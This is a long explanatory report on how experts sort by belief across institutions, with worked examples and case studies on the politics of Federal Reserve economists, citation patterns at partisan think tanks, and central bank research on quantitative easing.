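# How experts sort by belief across institutions: evidence from economics, climate science and public health, and what it means for AI safety organizations

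## What does it mean for experts to sort by belief, and why does it matter?

Experts sort by belief when those with similar beliefs cluster in the same institutions, whatever the cause. Economists work in central banks, universities and think tanks. Specialists in health risks work for regulators, manufacturers and campaign groups, and researchers who disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence work in companies, universities, government institutes and non-profit organizations. If belief were unrelated to workplace, the institutions in each field would have roughly the same mix of views. Experts have sorted to the extent that those mixes differ.

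Sorting by belief matters because almost everyone learns what experts think through institutions. A minister reads a central bank's forecast, and a journalist calls a company and then a charity. Experts are not much better placed, since they know their colleagues' opinions far better than those of experts elsewhere in their field.

The affiliation gap is the difference in average belief, or in average finding, between experts in one kind of institution and experts in another. The actual consensus is the distribution of beliefs among all the relevant experts, wherever they work. It does not imply agreement, so if a field splits 60 to 40, that split is the actual consensus. The perceived consensus is what an observer or an expert thinks that distribution is.

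A fourth term, the prior, is what an expert believed about a question before seeing the evidence under discussion. Two people with different priors can read the same evidence correctly and still disagree. Suppose Ruth starts out 80% sure that a chemical is harmful and Omar only 20% sure. Both read a trial whose result is twice as likely if the chemical is harmful as if it is harmless. If they update by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, Ruth becomes 89% sure and Omar 33% sure, so they remain far apart even though neither has made a mistake.

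### One hundred experts: an invented example

In a hypothetical field of 100 experts, 60 think a certain risk is high and 40 think it is low. The table compares two ways of dividing them between two institutes, North and South, with 50 people in each.

| | Evenly spread | Fully sorted |
|---|---|---|
| North | 30 high, 20 low | 50 high |
| South | 30 high, 20 low | 10 high, 40 low |
| Affiliation gap (share who think "high") | 0 points | 80 points |
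| Variance between the institutes | 0 of 0.24 | 0.16 of 0.24 |
| Majority positions | both "high" | one "high", one "low" |

The experts hold the same views in both columns, split 60 to 40. An outsider who counts institutional positions finds a tie when the experts have sorted. When the experts are evenly spread, the outsider finds both institutes on the "high" side and might report a unanimity that does not exist. Counting institutes misrepresents expert opinion in both cases, but it understates the majority when experts have sorted and overstates it when they are evenly spread.

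When expert opinion is more lopsided, a tie between institutes becomes false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when experts divide very unequally. Suppose 90 of the 100 experts think the risk is high. North employs 85 people, all of whom think the risk is high, and South employs 15, of whom 10 think it is low. The institutional positions are still tied at one each.

The variance row shows how much of the disagreement is between the institutes. If "high" counts as 1 and "low" as 0, the average over all 100 experts is 0.6, and the variance (the average squared distance from that average) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. After full sorting, North's average is 1 and South's is 0.2. Each is 0.4 from the overall average, so the variance between institutes is 0.4² = 0.16. The remaining 0.08 is disagreement within the institutes, all of it in South. Full sorting therefore raises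 the share of the variance that is between the institutes from zero to two thirds.

If experts judge the field by their colleagues, those at North will estimate that 100% of experts think the risk is high, and those at South will estimate 20%. The average of all 100 estimates is 60%, which is the correct share, even though no individual expert gave that estimate.

Models of social networks produce the same pattern. *Fitting In and Breaking Up* (2019) simulates people who change both their opinions and their contacts, and members of two separate communities can each come to believe that their own side is the majority. A similar error can occur even without clustering, according to *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (2015), because people's friends tend to have more friends than they do. A rare opinion can therefore look common if the few people who hold it know nearly everybody. In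 an expert field, these might be the people who sit on every panel.

### Six routes to an affiliation gap

A disagreement over homework between two neighbouring schools can illustrate all the routes. Oakfield sets homework every night, Elmwood sets none, and Elmwood's teachers think much less of homework than Oakfield's do.

Self-selection starts before anyone has met. A teacher who thinks homework does children no good applies to Elmwood and doesn't bother with Oakfield.

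Hiring can widen the gap. Elmwood's head interviews two applicants of equal ability and hires the one who shares her view. She may not notice that this decided her choice, because people easily mistake agreement with themselves for good judgement.

Attrition is a form of selection in which people who disagree with an institution leave it. An Elmwood teacher who comes to favour homework loses the argument in staff meetings for three years and then finds another job. The remaining staff now agree with each other more than before, although none of them has changed their mind.

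The psychologist Benjamin Schneider combined these three processes in his attraction-selection-attrition model. Jackson and Chung (2008) summarise the model in *The People Make the Place Complicated*. Similar people are drawn to an organization, it picks people who resemble its members, misfits leave, and the organization gradually becomes more psychologically uniform. Jackson and Chung add that other forces push organizations towards variety, so they need not become completely uniform. Schneider used "selection" only for hiring, but this report uses it for the part of an affiliation gap that exists because people with certain beliefs apply, are hired, are funded or stay.

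Funding is also a form of selection, though a less visible one. Suppose a publisher of exercise books pays for small classroom trials of homework. Some teachers measure speed at arithmetic, which drill improves, and others measure whether children still read for pleasure. The publisher renews the grants of the teachers who measure arithmetic. Those teachers then have more time to write, so they publish more, which gets them promoted. After ten years the research on homework is mostly about arithmetic and mostly favourable, even though every trial was honest. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, argue from the history of medicine and a formal model that industry money can bias a research community without corrupting any individual in it, provided that researchers use different methods and the system rewards merit. Money can also change what a person is willing to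 conclude, but that is a different mechanism from selection.

The last two routes begin after someone joins an institution. Together they make up influence, the part of a gap that exists because working there changes what people believe or report.

One possibility is that experts form their beliefs by learning on the job. A teacher comes to Elmwood with no opinion on homework, watches children do well without it for five years, and concludes, without pressure from anyone, that they don't need it. Her conclusion may be true in general or only of Elmwood's pupils, and she has had no chance to observe Oakfield's.

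The other is pressure over what people may publish. An Elmwood teacher with private doubts writes a piece for the parents' newsletter, and the head asks him to cut the paragraph about them. He still has the same doubts, but parents can't read about them in the newsletter.

### Why a gap does not reveal its cause, or who is right

North and South could move from the even spread to the sorted arrangement in two simple ways. Under pure selection, 20 people at North who think the risk is low swap jobs with 20 people at South who think it is high. Under pure influence, nobody moves, but North's staff persuade the 20 colleagues who think the risk is low that it is high, while 20 people at South change their minds from high to low. Either way, North ends with 50 "high" and South with 10 "high" and 40 "low", and the field as a whole still divides 60 to 40. A survey taken at the end would give the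 same results in both cases.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves that following people over time does not, in general, separate homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, from contagion, which is influence along those ties. In the paper's example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Ian may be copying Joey. The two may have become friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because both enjoy roller-coasters, a taste that comes from the same love of thrills. Or both may be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, and jumping is safer than staying.

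The shared love of thrills is the hardest to control for because no one has measured it. If a hidden trait affects both whom people associate with and how they later behave, an associate's past behaviour will predict a person's present behaviour even if neither influences the other. Controlling for the person's own past behaviour does not solve this. Among experts, the hidden trait might be a cautious temperament, which leads a young researcher to join North and also makes her a little more worried every year. Her colleagues would see her move towards North's view after she arrived and would naturally credit North's influence. Shalizi and Thomas's proof concerns ties between individuals, but they also cite an earlier result by the economist Charles Manski, which shows that the effect of a group's average behaviour on its members cannot be identified without strong assumptions either.

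To solve this problem, researchers have to measure the hidden trait or make strong assumptions about how it works. Even without doing so, they can learn more from some research designs, such as those that use the timing of job moves, than from a simple comparison.

Experts may also appear to sort by belief when they are sorting by something else, such as occupation. Jackson and Chung describe how a researcher who measures personality but not occupation in business units can attribute an effect of occupation to personality. Similarly, if North hires mostly engineers and South mostly economists, their staff may view a risk differently because of their training, even if neither institute considered applicants' views of the risk when hiring.

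How much we can learn from North's unanimity depends on its cause. If the 50 experts formed their views separately before they came, they represent 50 judgements, although they are unanimous only because of who came. If one persuasive director won them over, their effective sample size (the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information) is far below 50.

The gap also doesn't show which group is right. The table's figures don't depend on how large the risk actually is, so they could be the same whether North has seen a danger that South ignores or has overestimated one. Large scientific communities have been wrong before. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues note in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* that from the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift as hopeless, while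 those in South Africa were more open to it. They treat a difference of opinion between regions as a reason to investigate. The difference may come from bias, an echo chamber, or reasonable differences of professional judgement.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Researchers have several ways to detect sorting, and each has its own blind spots.

Voter records are the largest source. In the United States, a researcher can link party registrations to online career profiles and compute the political mix of an employer without a survey. But only 30 states and the District of Columbia record party, and the files show whether a person voted but not for whom. Chinoy and Koenen (2024), in *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market*, could match 40% of public LinkedIn profiles to a voter, and about a third of the people in their final sample belonged to neither main party. Results also depend on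 the measure used. *VRscores*, a data set of employers' politics built from registrations, correlates only moderately with measures built from political donations (0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and the two methods give opposite political leanings for one organization in five. A more fundamental limit is that registrations record party rather than beliefs about particular questions. They can show that a think tank employs mostly Republicans, but not what those employees expect a tax cut to do.

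Surveys that record the respondent's employer come closer, because everyone responds to the same exact statement. But Vickers and colleagues point out that bias can enter both when researchers draw up the list of people to contact and when those people decide whether to reply. Their own survey reached scientists at 30 institutions through a colleague at each, and 34% replied, which is high for such work. It left out scientists in industry, partly because they rarely have public email addresses, so it could not have found a gap between industry and academia. Late respondents also agreed less with the statement, and agreement fell from 95.2% halfway through the survey to 93.2% at the end. To protect anonymity, the survey excluded any field at any institution with fewer than ten scientists, since a unanimous vote in a small group would reveal everyone's answer. The same problem is a serious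 obstacle to surveying small organizations. People under pressure may also give answers that differ from what they think.

Comparisons of published findings avoid the problem of non-response. A researcher gathers papers on one question from different kinds of institution and compares the average results. This captures the output that policymakers use, and it can reach back decades. But a gap in findings can arise when researchers choose a topic or method, during any internal review, or at the journal. Institutions may also study different cases. A central bank studying its own country's policy and a university team studying another country's could reach different results and both be correct. Published work is also a slow guide to opinion. Vickers and colleagues note that it accumulates over years and that the exact claim of interest may not appear in it.

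Citation networks, which map who cites whom, can show whether two camps read each other. Researchers can build them without anyone's cooperation, and they can reveal divisions that span institutions or fall within one. But they are weak evidence of belief. Scholars cite work to attack it, and they cite whatever is close to their topic, so a dense cluster may be a school of thought or just a speciality. As with Ian and Joey, two authors who cite each other and agree may have agreed before either cited the other.

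Shared-data experiments, such as many-analysts studies, give independent teams the same question and the same data, so differences in their results come from the teams' choices. In an early example from 1857, a learned society asked four scholars to separately translate an Assyrian inscription they had not seen before. Their translations matched almost perfectly, which persuaded the society that the language had been deciphered. In *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2021) advise organizers not to tell the teams what results they expect, and to stop the teams from discussing their analyses until every team has submitted its first report. One extra analyst can be enough to show that the data allow opposite conclusions, but measuring how widely conclusions vary takes many more.

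This design lets a researcher studying sorting record each team's prior in advance and check whether it predicts the result. But because nobody assigns priors at random, analysts who expect different answers may also differ in training and skill, and volunteers may not resemble their colleagues. For these reasons, Aczel and colleagues suggest recruiting across experience, discipline and theoretical allegiance when the aim is to explain analysts' choices. Agreement among the teams also doesn't guarantee that they are right, because any flaws in the data affect them all.

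## Where do economists of different political leanings work?

The simplest way to look for sorting among economists is to count the Democrats and Republicans in each kind of workplace. In the United States, Democrats outnumber Republicans in every sector researchers have counted, but the margins vary widely.

For *Economists' policy views and voting* (2006), Klein and Stern surveyed 1,000 randomly chosen members of the American Economic Association (AEA), the main professional body for US economists. In spring 2003, they asked which party's candidates each member had mostly voted for over the previous ten years. Among the 264 who replied, there were 2.5 Democratic voters for every Republican voter.

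In a 2022 article in *The Independent Review*, Emre Kuvvet reported a much larger imbalance among economists at the US Federal Reserve, with 10.4 registered Democrats per registered Republican. The table gives both sets of ratios and the number of people each ratio is based on. The 2003 counts are calculated from Klein and Stern's ratios and totals.

| Economists | Measure | Democrats per Republican | People counted |
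|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Past votes, 2003 (Klein and Stern) | 2.9 | 78 to 27 |
| Public sector | Same | 4.1 | 29 to 7 |
| Private sector | Same | 1.4 | 33 to 24 |
| Independent research | Same | 4.3 | 13 to 3 |
| Federal Reserve, Board of Governors | Registration, 2021 (Kuvvet) | 48.5 | 97 to 2 |
| Federal Reserve, seven regional banks | Same | 6.2 | 111 to 18 |

Klein and Stern warn that their groups are small, and the ratio for independent researchers depends on only three Republicans. Among those who voted for either main party, 81% in the public sector voted Democratic, compared with 74% in universities and 58% in the private sector. The difference between the public and private sectors is probably too large to be chance, but the difference between the public sector and universities could easily be chance.

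Langbert (2020), in *Republicans Need Not Apply*, used voter registrations, so his figures are more comparable with Kuvvet's. He found about 4 Democrats per Republican among AEA members, 4.1 among academic members, and 2.5 among members outside both academia and government. The ratio rose to 13 among the people he called "players", who were the association's officers, editors and authors, and anyone the authors thanked in print. When he counted the players' political donations instead of their registrations, the ratio was 81, about six times as high.

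None of these ratios covers the whole profession. Klein and Stern cite an estimate that only about 55% of academic economists belong to the AEA, and they ask whether its members lean further left than economists in general.

### The Federal Reserve count and its critics

The Federal Reserve consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional banks. In spring 2021 Kuvvet took the names of 785 economists from the websites of the Board and seven of the banks, and looked them up in voter files. He left out the other five banks because their states either do not record party or do not share the records with scholars. Texas and Georgia don't register voters by party, so there he used the party primary each economist had most recently voted in.

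Of the 785 economists, 410 were not registered to vote, 146 had registered without a party, and one was a Libertarian. The ratio of 10.4 therefore describes only 228 people, or 29% of the list. At the Board it describes 99 people out of 416, and finding two more Republicans among the rest would halve the ratio of 48.5. The regional ratios are even more sensitive to small changes. They range from 3 in Cleveland to 12 in San Francisco because Cleveland had four registered Republicans and San Francisco had one, while both banks had 12 registered Democrats. Atlanta had four Democrats and no Republicans, so it has no ratio.

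Kuvvet presents the imbalance as a threat to the Fed's standing as a neutral institution. He published in *The Independent Review*, the journal of a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, and his choice of question and interpretation may reflect that outlook. The count is easier to trust, because anyone with the same voter files could repeat it.

The economist Menzie Chinn objected in Econbrowser's *Party Affiliations of Fed Economists and Purported Political Homogeneity* that Kuvvet gave no confidence intervals, so readers cannot judge whether the Fed differs from the rest of the profession. A rough calculation suggests that it does. If the 228 economists were a random sample, the 95% interval would be about 7 to 17 Democrats per Republican, well above Langbert's ratio of 4.

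Chinn's objection about the missing people is harder to answer, since the largest group at the Board, by far, is "not registered". Kuvvet anticipated this, citing evidence from campaign donations that professors without a party registration have much the same politics as registered ones. But that evidence covers only professors who donated, and it may not apply to Fed economists who neither register nor donate. Chinn and two of his blog's readers discussed who the unregistered economists might be, though none of them had data. One reader, who reported having worked at the Board, wrote that most were foreign citizens, mainly Europeans who leaned Democratic. The other guessed that many were Republicans who preferred not to advertise it. Chinn replied to the former employee that non-citizens write memos and studies too, and that he would not assume economists from East Asia lean Democratic.

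Chinn also questioned what party membership reveals about an economist. Republican politicians, he argued, have moved away from balanced budgets, free trade and central bank independence, so an economist could leave the party without changing any economic opinions. He mentions Gregory Mankiw, who left the party in 2019. Mankiw and John Taylor, another Republican, both contributed central ideas to New Keynesian economics, which explains recessions partly by how slowly prices and wages adjust.

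This argument could also explain Kuvvet's results by age. He found 20 Democrats per Republican among Fed economists aged 40 or under and 7 per Republican among those over 60, and concludes that the Fed will probably become less politically diverse. The same pattern could appear if younger economists chose a party after the Republicans changed, while older ones kept their earlier registration. In that case, the age groups might differ in party but hardly at all in their economic views.

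Kuvvet found 22 Democrats per Republican among people in leadership positions, compared with 7 among other staff, though only four of the leaders were Republicans. Langbert likewise found that the imbalance grows towards the top of the AEA. Promotion might favour Democrats, or Republicans might leave before they reach senior posts, perhaps for the private sector. A single year's registrations are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

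### Does the party balance predict the forecasts?

If the political leanings of Fed economists affect their work, inflation forecasts are a good place to look, because everyone later learns the right answer. Gandrud and Grafström (2015), in *Inflated Expectations*, studied the forecasts that staff at the Board prepare before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. They calculated each error as a proportion of actual inflation:

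error = (forecast − actual inflation) / actual inflation

Staff forecasts of inflation made two quarters ahead between 1969 and 2007 were on average 13% too high under Democratic presidents and 11% too low under Republican ones. If inflation turned out to be 4%, a typical forecast would have been about 4.5% under a Democrat and 3.6% under a Republican. After controlling for government spending, unemployment, recessions and changes in interest rates, Gandrud and Grafström still estimated that forecasts were 18% too high under Democrats and 12% too low under Republicans.

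The staff forecast too much inflation under Democratic presidents, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they had wanted to help those presidents. A forecast of high inflation gives the committee a reason to raise interest rates, which slows the economy and loses the president votes.

Gandrud and Grafström conclude that staff relied on a rule of thumb that led them to expect Democratic presidents to cause more inflation, and Republican presidents less, than they actually did. A forecaster of either party could make that mistake. Forecasters who wanted to help Republicans would have biased their figures most just before elections, because voters respond mainly to the economy in the last year before they vote. The errors did not change as elections approached.

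The evidence for this rule of thumb is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. The main analysis covers 135 quarters but only three Democratic terms, one under Jimmy Carter and two under Bill Clinton. Quarters within a presidency share the same oil prices and Fed chairs, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of presidencies than to 135. The result held when any one term was excluded. But the pattern was not uniform, since staff often overpredicted inflation under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush. Inflation had fallen quickly by then, and the forecasts may have been slow to follow.

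Researchers also can't simply combine this study with Kuvvet's, because the last forecast dates from 2007 and the party registrations from 2021. The Fed also publishes only a joint forecast, so outsiders can't match individual staff members' parties to their forecasts. Together, the two studies don't support the idea that a Democratic staff produces forecasts that help Democrats, but they don't rule it out for recent years.

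Party affiliation is a poor guide to the beliefs that matter in a central bank. Gandrud and Grafström note that researchers usually assume central bankers are more "conservative" than the average citizen, meaning more averse to inflation, but an economist with that aversion can still vote for Democrats. A central bank may also have a stake in how people judge its policies, such as bond purchases, whatever the politics of its staff. Testing directly whether political views alter results would require a many-analysts study.

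### What think tanks on each side cite

While the Fed is supposed to be neutral, many think tanks openly take a side. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, compared the research the two sides cite. They collected 191,118 documents from 121 American think tanks with a clear ideological leaning and 49,345 reports and hearings from committees of Congress, then linked their references to a database of scientific papers. They excluded centrist and nonpartisan think tanks, so their results would exaggerate the division if applied to think tanks as a whole.

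Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite any science as those from right-leaning ones. In Congress, documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite any science as those from Republican-controlled ones. When a committee switched from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times in the following two-year term. The committee still covered the same policy areas, so the most likely cause is the change of control and the different staff, witnesses and priorities that came with it.

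The two sides also cited mostly different papers. Furnas and Wang (2026) examined 191,244 papers in a follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, and found that only 6.7% were cited by both sides. Chance alone would have produced 14.1%.

To calculate the chance figure, Furnas and Wang shuffled the party labels at random among the citations, keeping the number of citations each paper received and the number each side made the same. They then counted the papers with at least one citation from each side. This count is the overlap we would expect if politics had no effect on who cites what.

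An invented example shows why the comparison is necessary. Suppose that the left makes 80% of all citations, the right makes 20%, and politics has no effect on which papers each side cites. A paper with one citation can't be cited by both sides, but a paper with two citations has one from each side with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. For a paper with *n* citations, the probability that both sides cite it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ − 0.2ⁿ, which reaches 0.59 when *n* is 4. If 80 papers have one citation each and 20 have two, we should expect both sides to cite 20 × 0.32 = 6.4 of the 100 papers. Finding six such papers would therefore not be evidence of partisanship, though a rate of three per 100 would be if the collection were large enough.

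The 6.7% overlap is low partly because most papers have too few citations for much overlap to be possible. The better evidence is that it is less than half the 14.1% expected by chance. The 2025 study also found that, among papers with at least two citations, 20.5% were cited by think tanks on both sides, compared with 50.6% expected by chance. In Congress, the figures were 31.1% and 58.7%.

Even this comparison may overstate the effect of politics. Shuffling the labels treats every citation as a separate decision, but an author who cites a paper in one report will often cite it again in the next. That habit would keep a paper's citations on one side even if the author had no political motive.

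Another innocent explanation is that the two sides write about different subjects. To test this, Furnas, LaPira and Wang paired documents from opposite sides that had almost identical titles. The overlap in citations was still far below the level expected by chance. In one pair, the left-of-centre Urban Institute and the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute each wrote about the minimum wage. Together they cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both documents. The Urban Institute cited several papers on how a minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost only papers on jobs and labour supply.

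In economics, the overlap between the papers cited by the two parties was about half the level expected by chance, compared with 20 to 25% of that level in computer science and the humanities. Papers cited by both sides were relatively common on markets, taxation and the cost of healthcare, and rare on race and gender. In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan cited science is rarely used by policymakers*, Furnas gives tax policy as an example of partial overlap, where the parties have different goals but still cite some of the same economists.

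The papers that both sides cited also tend to be more prominent. On average, other scientists cited them 63 times as often as was normal for their field, compared with about 35 times for papers that only one side cited.

Since citations are weak evidence of belief, the economists at these institutions may not dispute the findings in the papers they leave out.

### How economists can agree while their institutions look opposed

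Economists agree much more in direct surveys than the think tanks' references would suggest. In *Views among Economists: Professional Consensus or Point-Counterpoint?* (2013), Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl analysed answers from a panel of prominent academic economists whom the University of Chicago's business school polls on policy. They found broad agreement and little sign that panel members divided by department or party. The panel consists of professors at leading universities, so we can't infer from it whether economists in think tanks would give the same answers.

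In Klein and Stern's broader sample, economists agreed much more on some questions than on others. Tariffs that protect American industries were opposed by 87% and favoured by 5%. Mankiw (2006) points out in *Are all economists free-market purists?* that economists of both parties oppose such tariffs. On minimum wage laws, 47% were in favour and 38% were against, and most of the others had mixed feelings.

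Party differences among economists also look milder than those among politicians. *Is There a Free-Market Economist in the House?* (Klein and Stern, 2007) used the same survey and estimated that only about 8% of AEA members support free-market principles, and that even the average Republican member holds moderate views.

Klein and Stern averaged each survey respondent's answers to 18 policy questions on a scale from 1 (strong support for government intervention) to 5 (strong opposition). The average was 2.6 both for the whole sample and for the academics, who made up about half of it, so the non-academics must also have averaged close to 2.6. This is some evidence against sorting, but the non-academics include both public- and private-sector economists, and any differences between those two groups could have cancelled out.

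Even with this much agreement among economists, the institutions that employ them can look evenly split. If 5% of 10,000 economists supported tariffs, that would be 500 people, far more than a protectionist think tank needs to hire. Hiring alone can therefore create a false balance like the tie between North and South. Selective use of evidence can have a similar effect. In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds science used differently by policymakers in different parties* (2025), Furnas describes a general consensus among economists on US trade policy and suggests that partisans with different commitments may pick the facts that suit them.

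Institutions can also oppose each other when their economists agree on all the facts. Suppose they all agree that a higher minimum wage would raise the pay of 100 workers in a town and put five others out of work. One think tank publishes a report on the raises and recommends the increase, while another publishes a report on the lost jobs and opposes it. Each cites sound research, and the two lists of references barely overlap, much like those of the Urban Institute and the Employment Policies Institute. Someone who reads only the recommendations will think the economists disagree about the effects of a minimum wage, but they disagree only about whether the raises justify the loss of five jobs.

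## Why do central bank researchers report larger effects of their own policies?

In quantitative easing (QE), a central bank creates money and uses it to buy large amounts of government bonds and other long-term assets. The purchases raise bond prices and lower long-term interest rates, which encourages households and companies to borrow and spend.

Central banks turned to quantitative easing (QE) after the 2008 financial crisis, and their own economists wrote much of the research on whether it worked. These papers record what economists concluded about a particular policy, which the party registrations of Fed staff do not. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared central bank papers with papers from elsewhere and found that the central bank papers report larger effects on output and inflation. Two former Bank of England economists dispute the size of the gap,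 and nobody has established its cause.

### How the study compared 54 papers

Fabo and colleagues looked for papers released before July 2018 that estimated the effect of QE on output or prices in the United States, the United Kingdom or the euro area. They searched two databases with 40 keywords, then followed the references and citations of every relevant paper they found. They found 54 papers by 116 authors. About a fifth of the papers were on related policies, such as long-term loans to banks.

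Central bank staff accounted for 60% of the authorships. The study classifies nearly everyone else as an academic, including a few authors from the International Monetary Fund and private companies. It counts each author from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which works closely with central banks, as half a central banker.

To put the results on a common scale, Fabo and colleagues took each paper's headline estimate and expressed it as a percentage difference:

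effect = (level with QE − level without QE) / level without QE

"Fifty Shades of QE" compares estimated effects on output and the price level, both at their peak and at the end of the period studied. It divides each effect by the size of the programme as a percentage of GDP. For example, a 2016 paper by Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek of the Bank of England estimated that the first British programme, worth 13% of GDP, raised output by 3.5% at the peak, or 0.27% for each 1% of GDP spent. Their estimate for the first American programme was smaller, at 1.16%, but "Fifty Shades of QE" puts that programme at 2.08% of GDP, so the scaled effect is larger, at 0.56%.

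The table shows the average peak effects, with medians in brackets. It leaves out papers whose only link to central banking was a BIS author.

| Peak effect | Central bank papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Output, whole programme | 1.75% (1.53%) | 1.00% (1.00%) |
| Output, per 1% of GDP spent | 0.28% (0.18%) | 0.11% (0.10%) |
| Prices, whole programme | 1.79% (1.17%) | 0.54% (0.40%) |
| Prices, per 1% of GDP spent | 0.24% (0.15%) | 0.05% (0.04%) |

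Fabo and colleagues then used regression to control for the country studied, the number of authors and their experience. Papers written entirely by central bankers reported peak effects that were on average 0.72 percentage points larger for output, and 1.28 points larger for prices, than papers with no central bankers. If affiliation made no difference, gaps at least this large would arise by chance about 8.5% of the time for output and 1% for prices. Papers by mixed teams usually fell in between.

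The scaled figures make the effects of the first American programme look large because Fabo and colleagues divided them by the programme's government bond purchases alone, leaving out the mortgage-backed securities and agency debt that the Fed also bought. Five of the central bank estimates for output cover only that programme, and none of the academic estimates do. Without those five, the central bank average falls from 0.28% to 0.21%, and the gap with the academic average shrinks by about two fifths.

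Fabo and colleagues checked whether the gap remained when they compared papers on the same programme. It kept its direction in all 36 versions of their analysis, but it was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 17, down from 25 before this check.

### Significance and tone

All the central bank papers that tested for statistical significance found that QE had a significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers. That half is five of ten estimates, and two of the five insignificant estimates come from the same paper. For inflation, the shares were 89% and 75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Central bankers were also somewhat less likely to use the strict 95% confidence level, and a looser level makes it easier to get a significant result.

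Fabo and colleagues measured the tone of each abstract by subtracting its share of negative adjectives, such as "small" and "weak", from its share of positive ones, such as "large" and "effective". Abstracts by central bankers scored 0.85 standard deviations higher. Central bankers still used more positive language when the analysis controlled for the size of the effect on output.

The tone result depends on the word list, which Fabo and colleagues wrote themselves. Two standard lists showed no significant difference. Fabo and colleagues reasonably object that those lists don't suit economics, since "argue" is negative on one of them. But the most common positive word on their own list is "significant", so their tone score partly repeats the finding about statistical significance.

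### Career incentives and managers' review

A central bank economist may worry that unwelcome findings will hurt her chances of promotion, whether or not her managers would punish her for them. *Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, describes how career concerns could influence research without open pressure. A head of research who wants a promotion may not want to defend an inconvenient paper to the bank's board. He may find it easier to suggest that a different statistical model or a reworded abstract would make the paper stronger.

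To test for career incentives, the researchers ranked job titles from 1 to 6 and recorded each central banker's next career move after a paper came out. The 33 usable cases, from 27 people, were 19 promotions, 4 demotions and 10 moves at the same rank. Reporting a peak effect on output that was one standard deviation (1.21 percentage points) larger was associated with an extra 0.59 of a rank, where one rank is the step from economist to senior economist.

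This evidence is thin. The regression behind that figure has 31 observations and about ten control variables. Reported effects on inflation did not predict careers, and the link between careers and reported effects on output lost significance when the researchers added authors who had no recorded career move within five years. Even a solid correlation would have other explanations. Fabo and colleagues point out that employees devoted enough to their bank to shade their results may also work harder, and the bank may promote them for that.

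Fabo and colleagues tested whether the gap is widest when central bankers study their own bank's programme, as we would expect if they were defending their employer. They didn't find this pattern, but few papers cover more than one country, so the test could easily have missed it.

Managers can also affect research directly. Fabo and colleagues surveyed the heads of research at 54 central banks, and 24 replied. Managers at least sometimes assigned research topics at 17 of these banks and reviewed drafts at 21. At 16, the head of research had to approve every paper before release, and at eight the bank's board was at least sometimes involved in approval. University economists face little or no such oversight.

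The survey shows that managers can influence results, but not that they do so to favour QE. Many heads of research see their job as helping staff write better papers. The banks that replied also overlap only modestly with those whose economists wrote the QE papers.

The gap could arise even if bank managers had no opinion about QE. At 18 of the 24 banks, managers at least sometimes reject papers because the results are "not robust or not significant". A bank that applied this rule to every topic would release mostly papers that found an effect.

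The leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly opposed the ECB's bond purchases, so if researchers follow their managers' views, Bundesbank papers should report smaller effects. Their estimates of the peak effect on output were 0.88 percentage points below those of academics, while those of other euro area central banks were 0.44 points above. But only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output, and the same economist, Kühl, wrote one and co-wrote the other, so the difference may reflect his models more than his managers' views. Bundesbank estimates of the effect on inflation were higher than those of academics, which Fabo and colleagues find unsurprising because many German critics feared that the purchases would raise prices too much.

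### Believers, better models and surprising results

Selection could produce the same gap even if no one deliberately slanted their results. Economists who believe that policy can steer the economy may choose to work at central banks, while sceptics stay in universities, much as policymakers may hold their views before appointment. Each group may then give more credit to evidence that fits its priors and get encouraging comments from like-minded colleagues. Fabo and colleagues have no evidence for or against this explanation. To test it, they would need to know what the researchers in each group believed about QE before joining their institutions.

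Central bank researchers may report larger effects because their estimates are more accurate. They know their banks' programmes well, and their banks may screen out weak papers before release. Fabo and colleagues doubt that quality explains the gap, because central bank and academic papers had similar publication records and appeared in journals of similar standing. The gap also remained when they looked only at published papers or gave more weight to frequently cited ones.

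These checks can't show whose estimates are more accurate. Fabo and colleagues found that papers reporting larger effects on output were more likely to get published, so journals may select papers partly for their results. A central bank's inside knowledge could also improve an estimate without getting the paper into a better journal.

Central bankers are also more likely to use models that simulate an economy from assumptions about how households and companies behave, while academics more often use statistical models that estimate how output, prices and interest rates have moved together in the past. The type of model doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Fabo and colleagues controlled for it, the gap remained positive in all 36 versions of the analysis and grew in 27. Differences between models of the same type could still contribute to the gap, since both types require many choices.

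A central banker suggested to Fabo and colleagues that academics might be the biased ones, since an academic could build a reputation by showing that vast spending by central banks had achieved nothing. Fabo and colleagues reply that null results are usually harder to publish because journals prefer papers that find an effect. They also argue that junior academics, who still need to earn a permanent post, should be most tempted to report no effect, yet the gap was wider among papers with senior authors. However, most of those seniority results were not statistically significant at the 5% level, and journals may be more willing to publish a null result when the policy is famous.

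### Does the gap depend on a few very large estimates?

Weale and Wieladek (2022), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, reran the analysis on the same data with different statistical methods. Both had worked at the Bank of England, and several of the 54 papers were their own. Fabo and Jančoková, who co-wrote the original analysis, also worked for central banks, and their co-author Ľuboš Pástor sat on the board of Slovakia's central bank.

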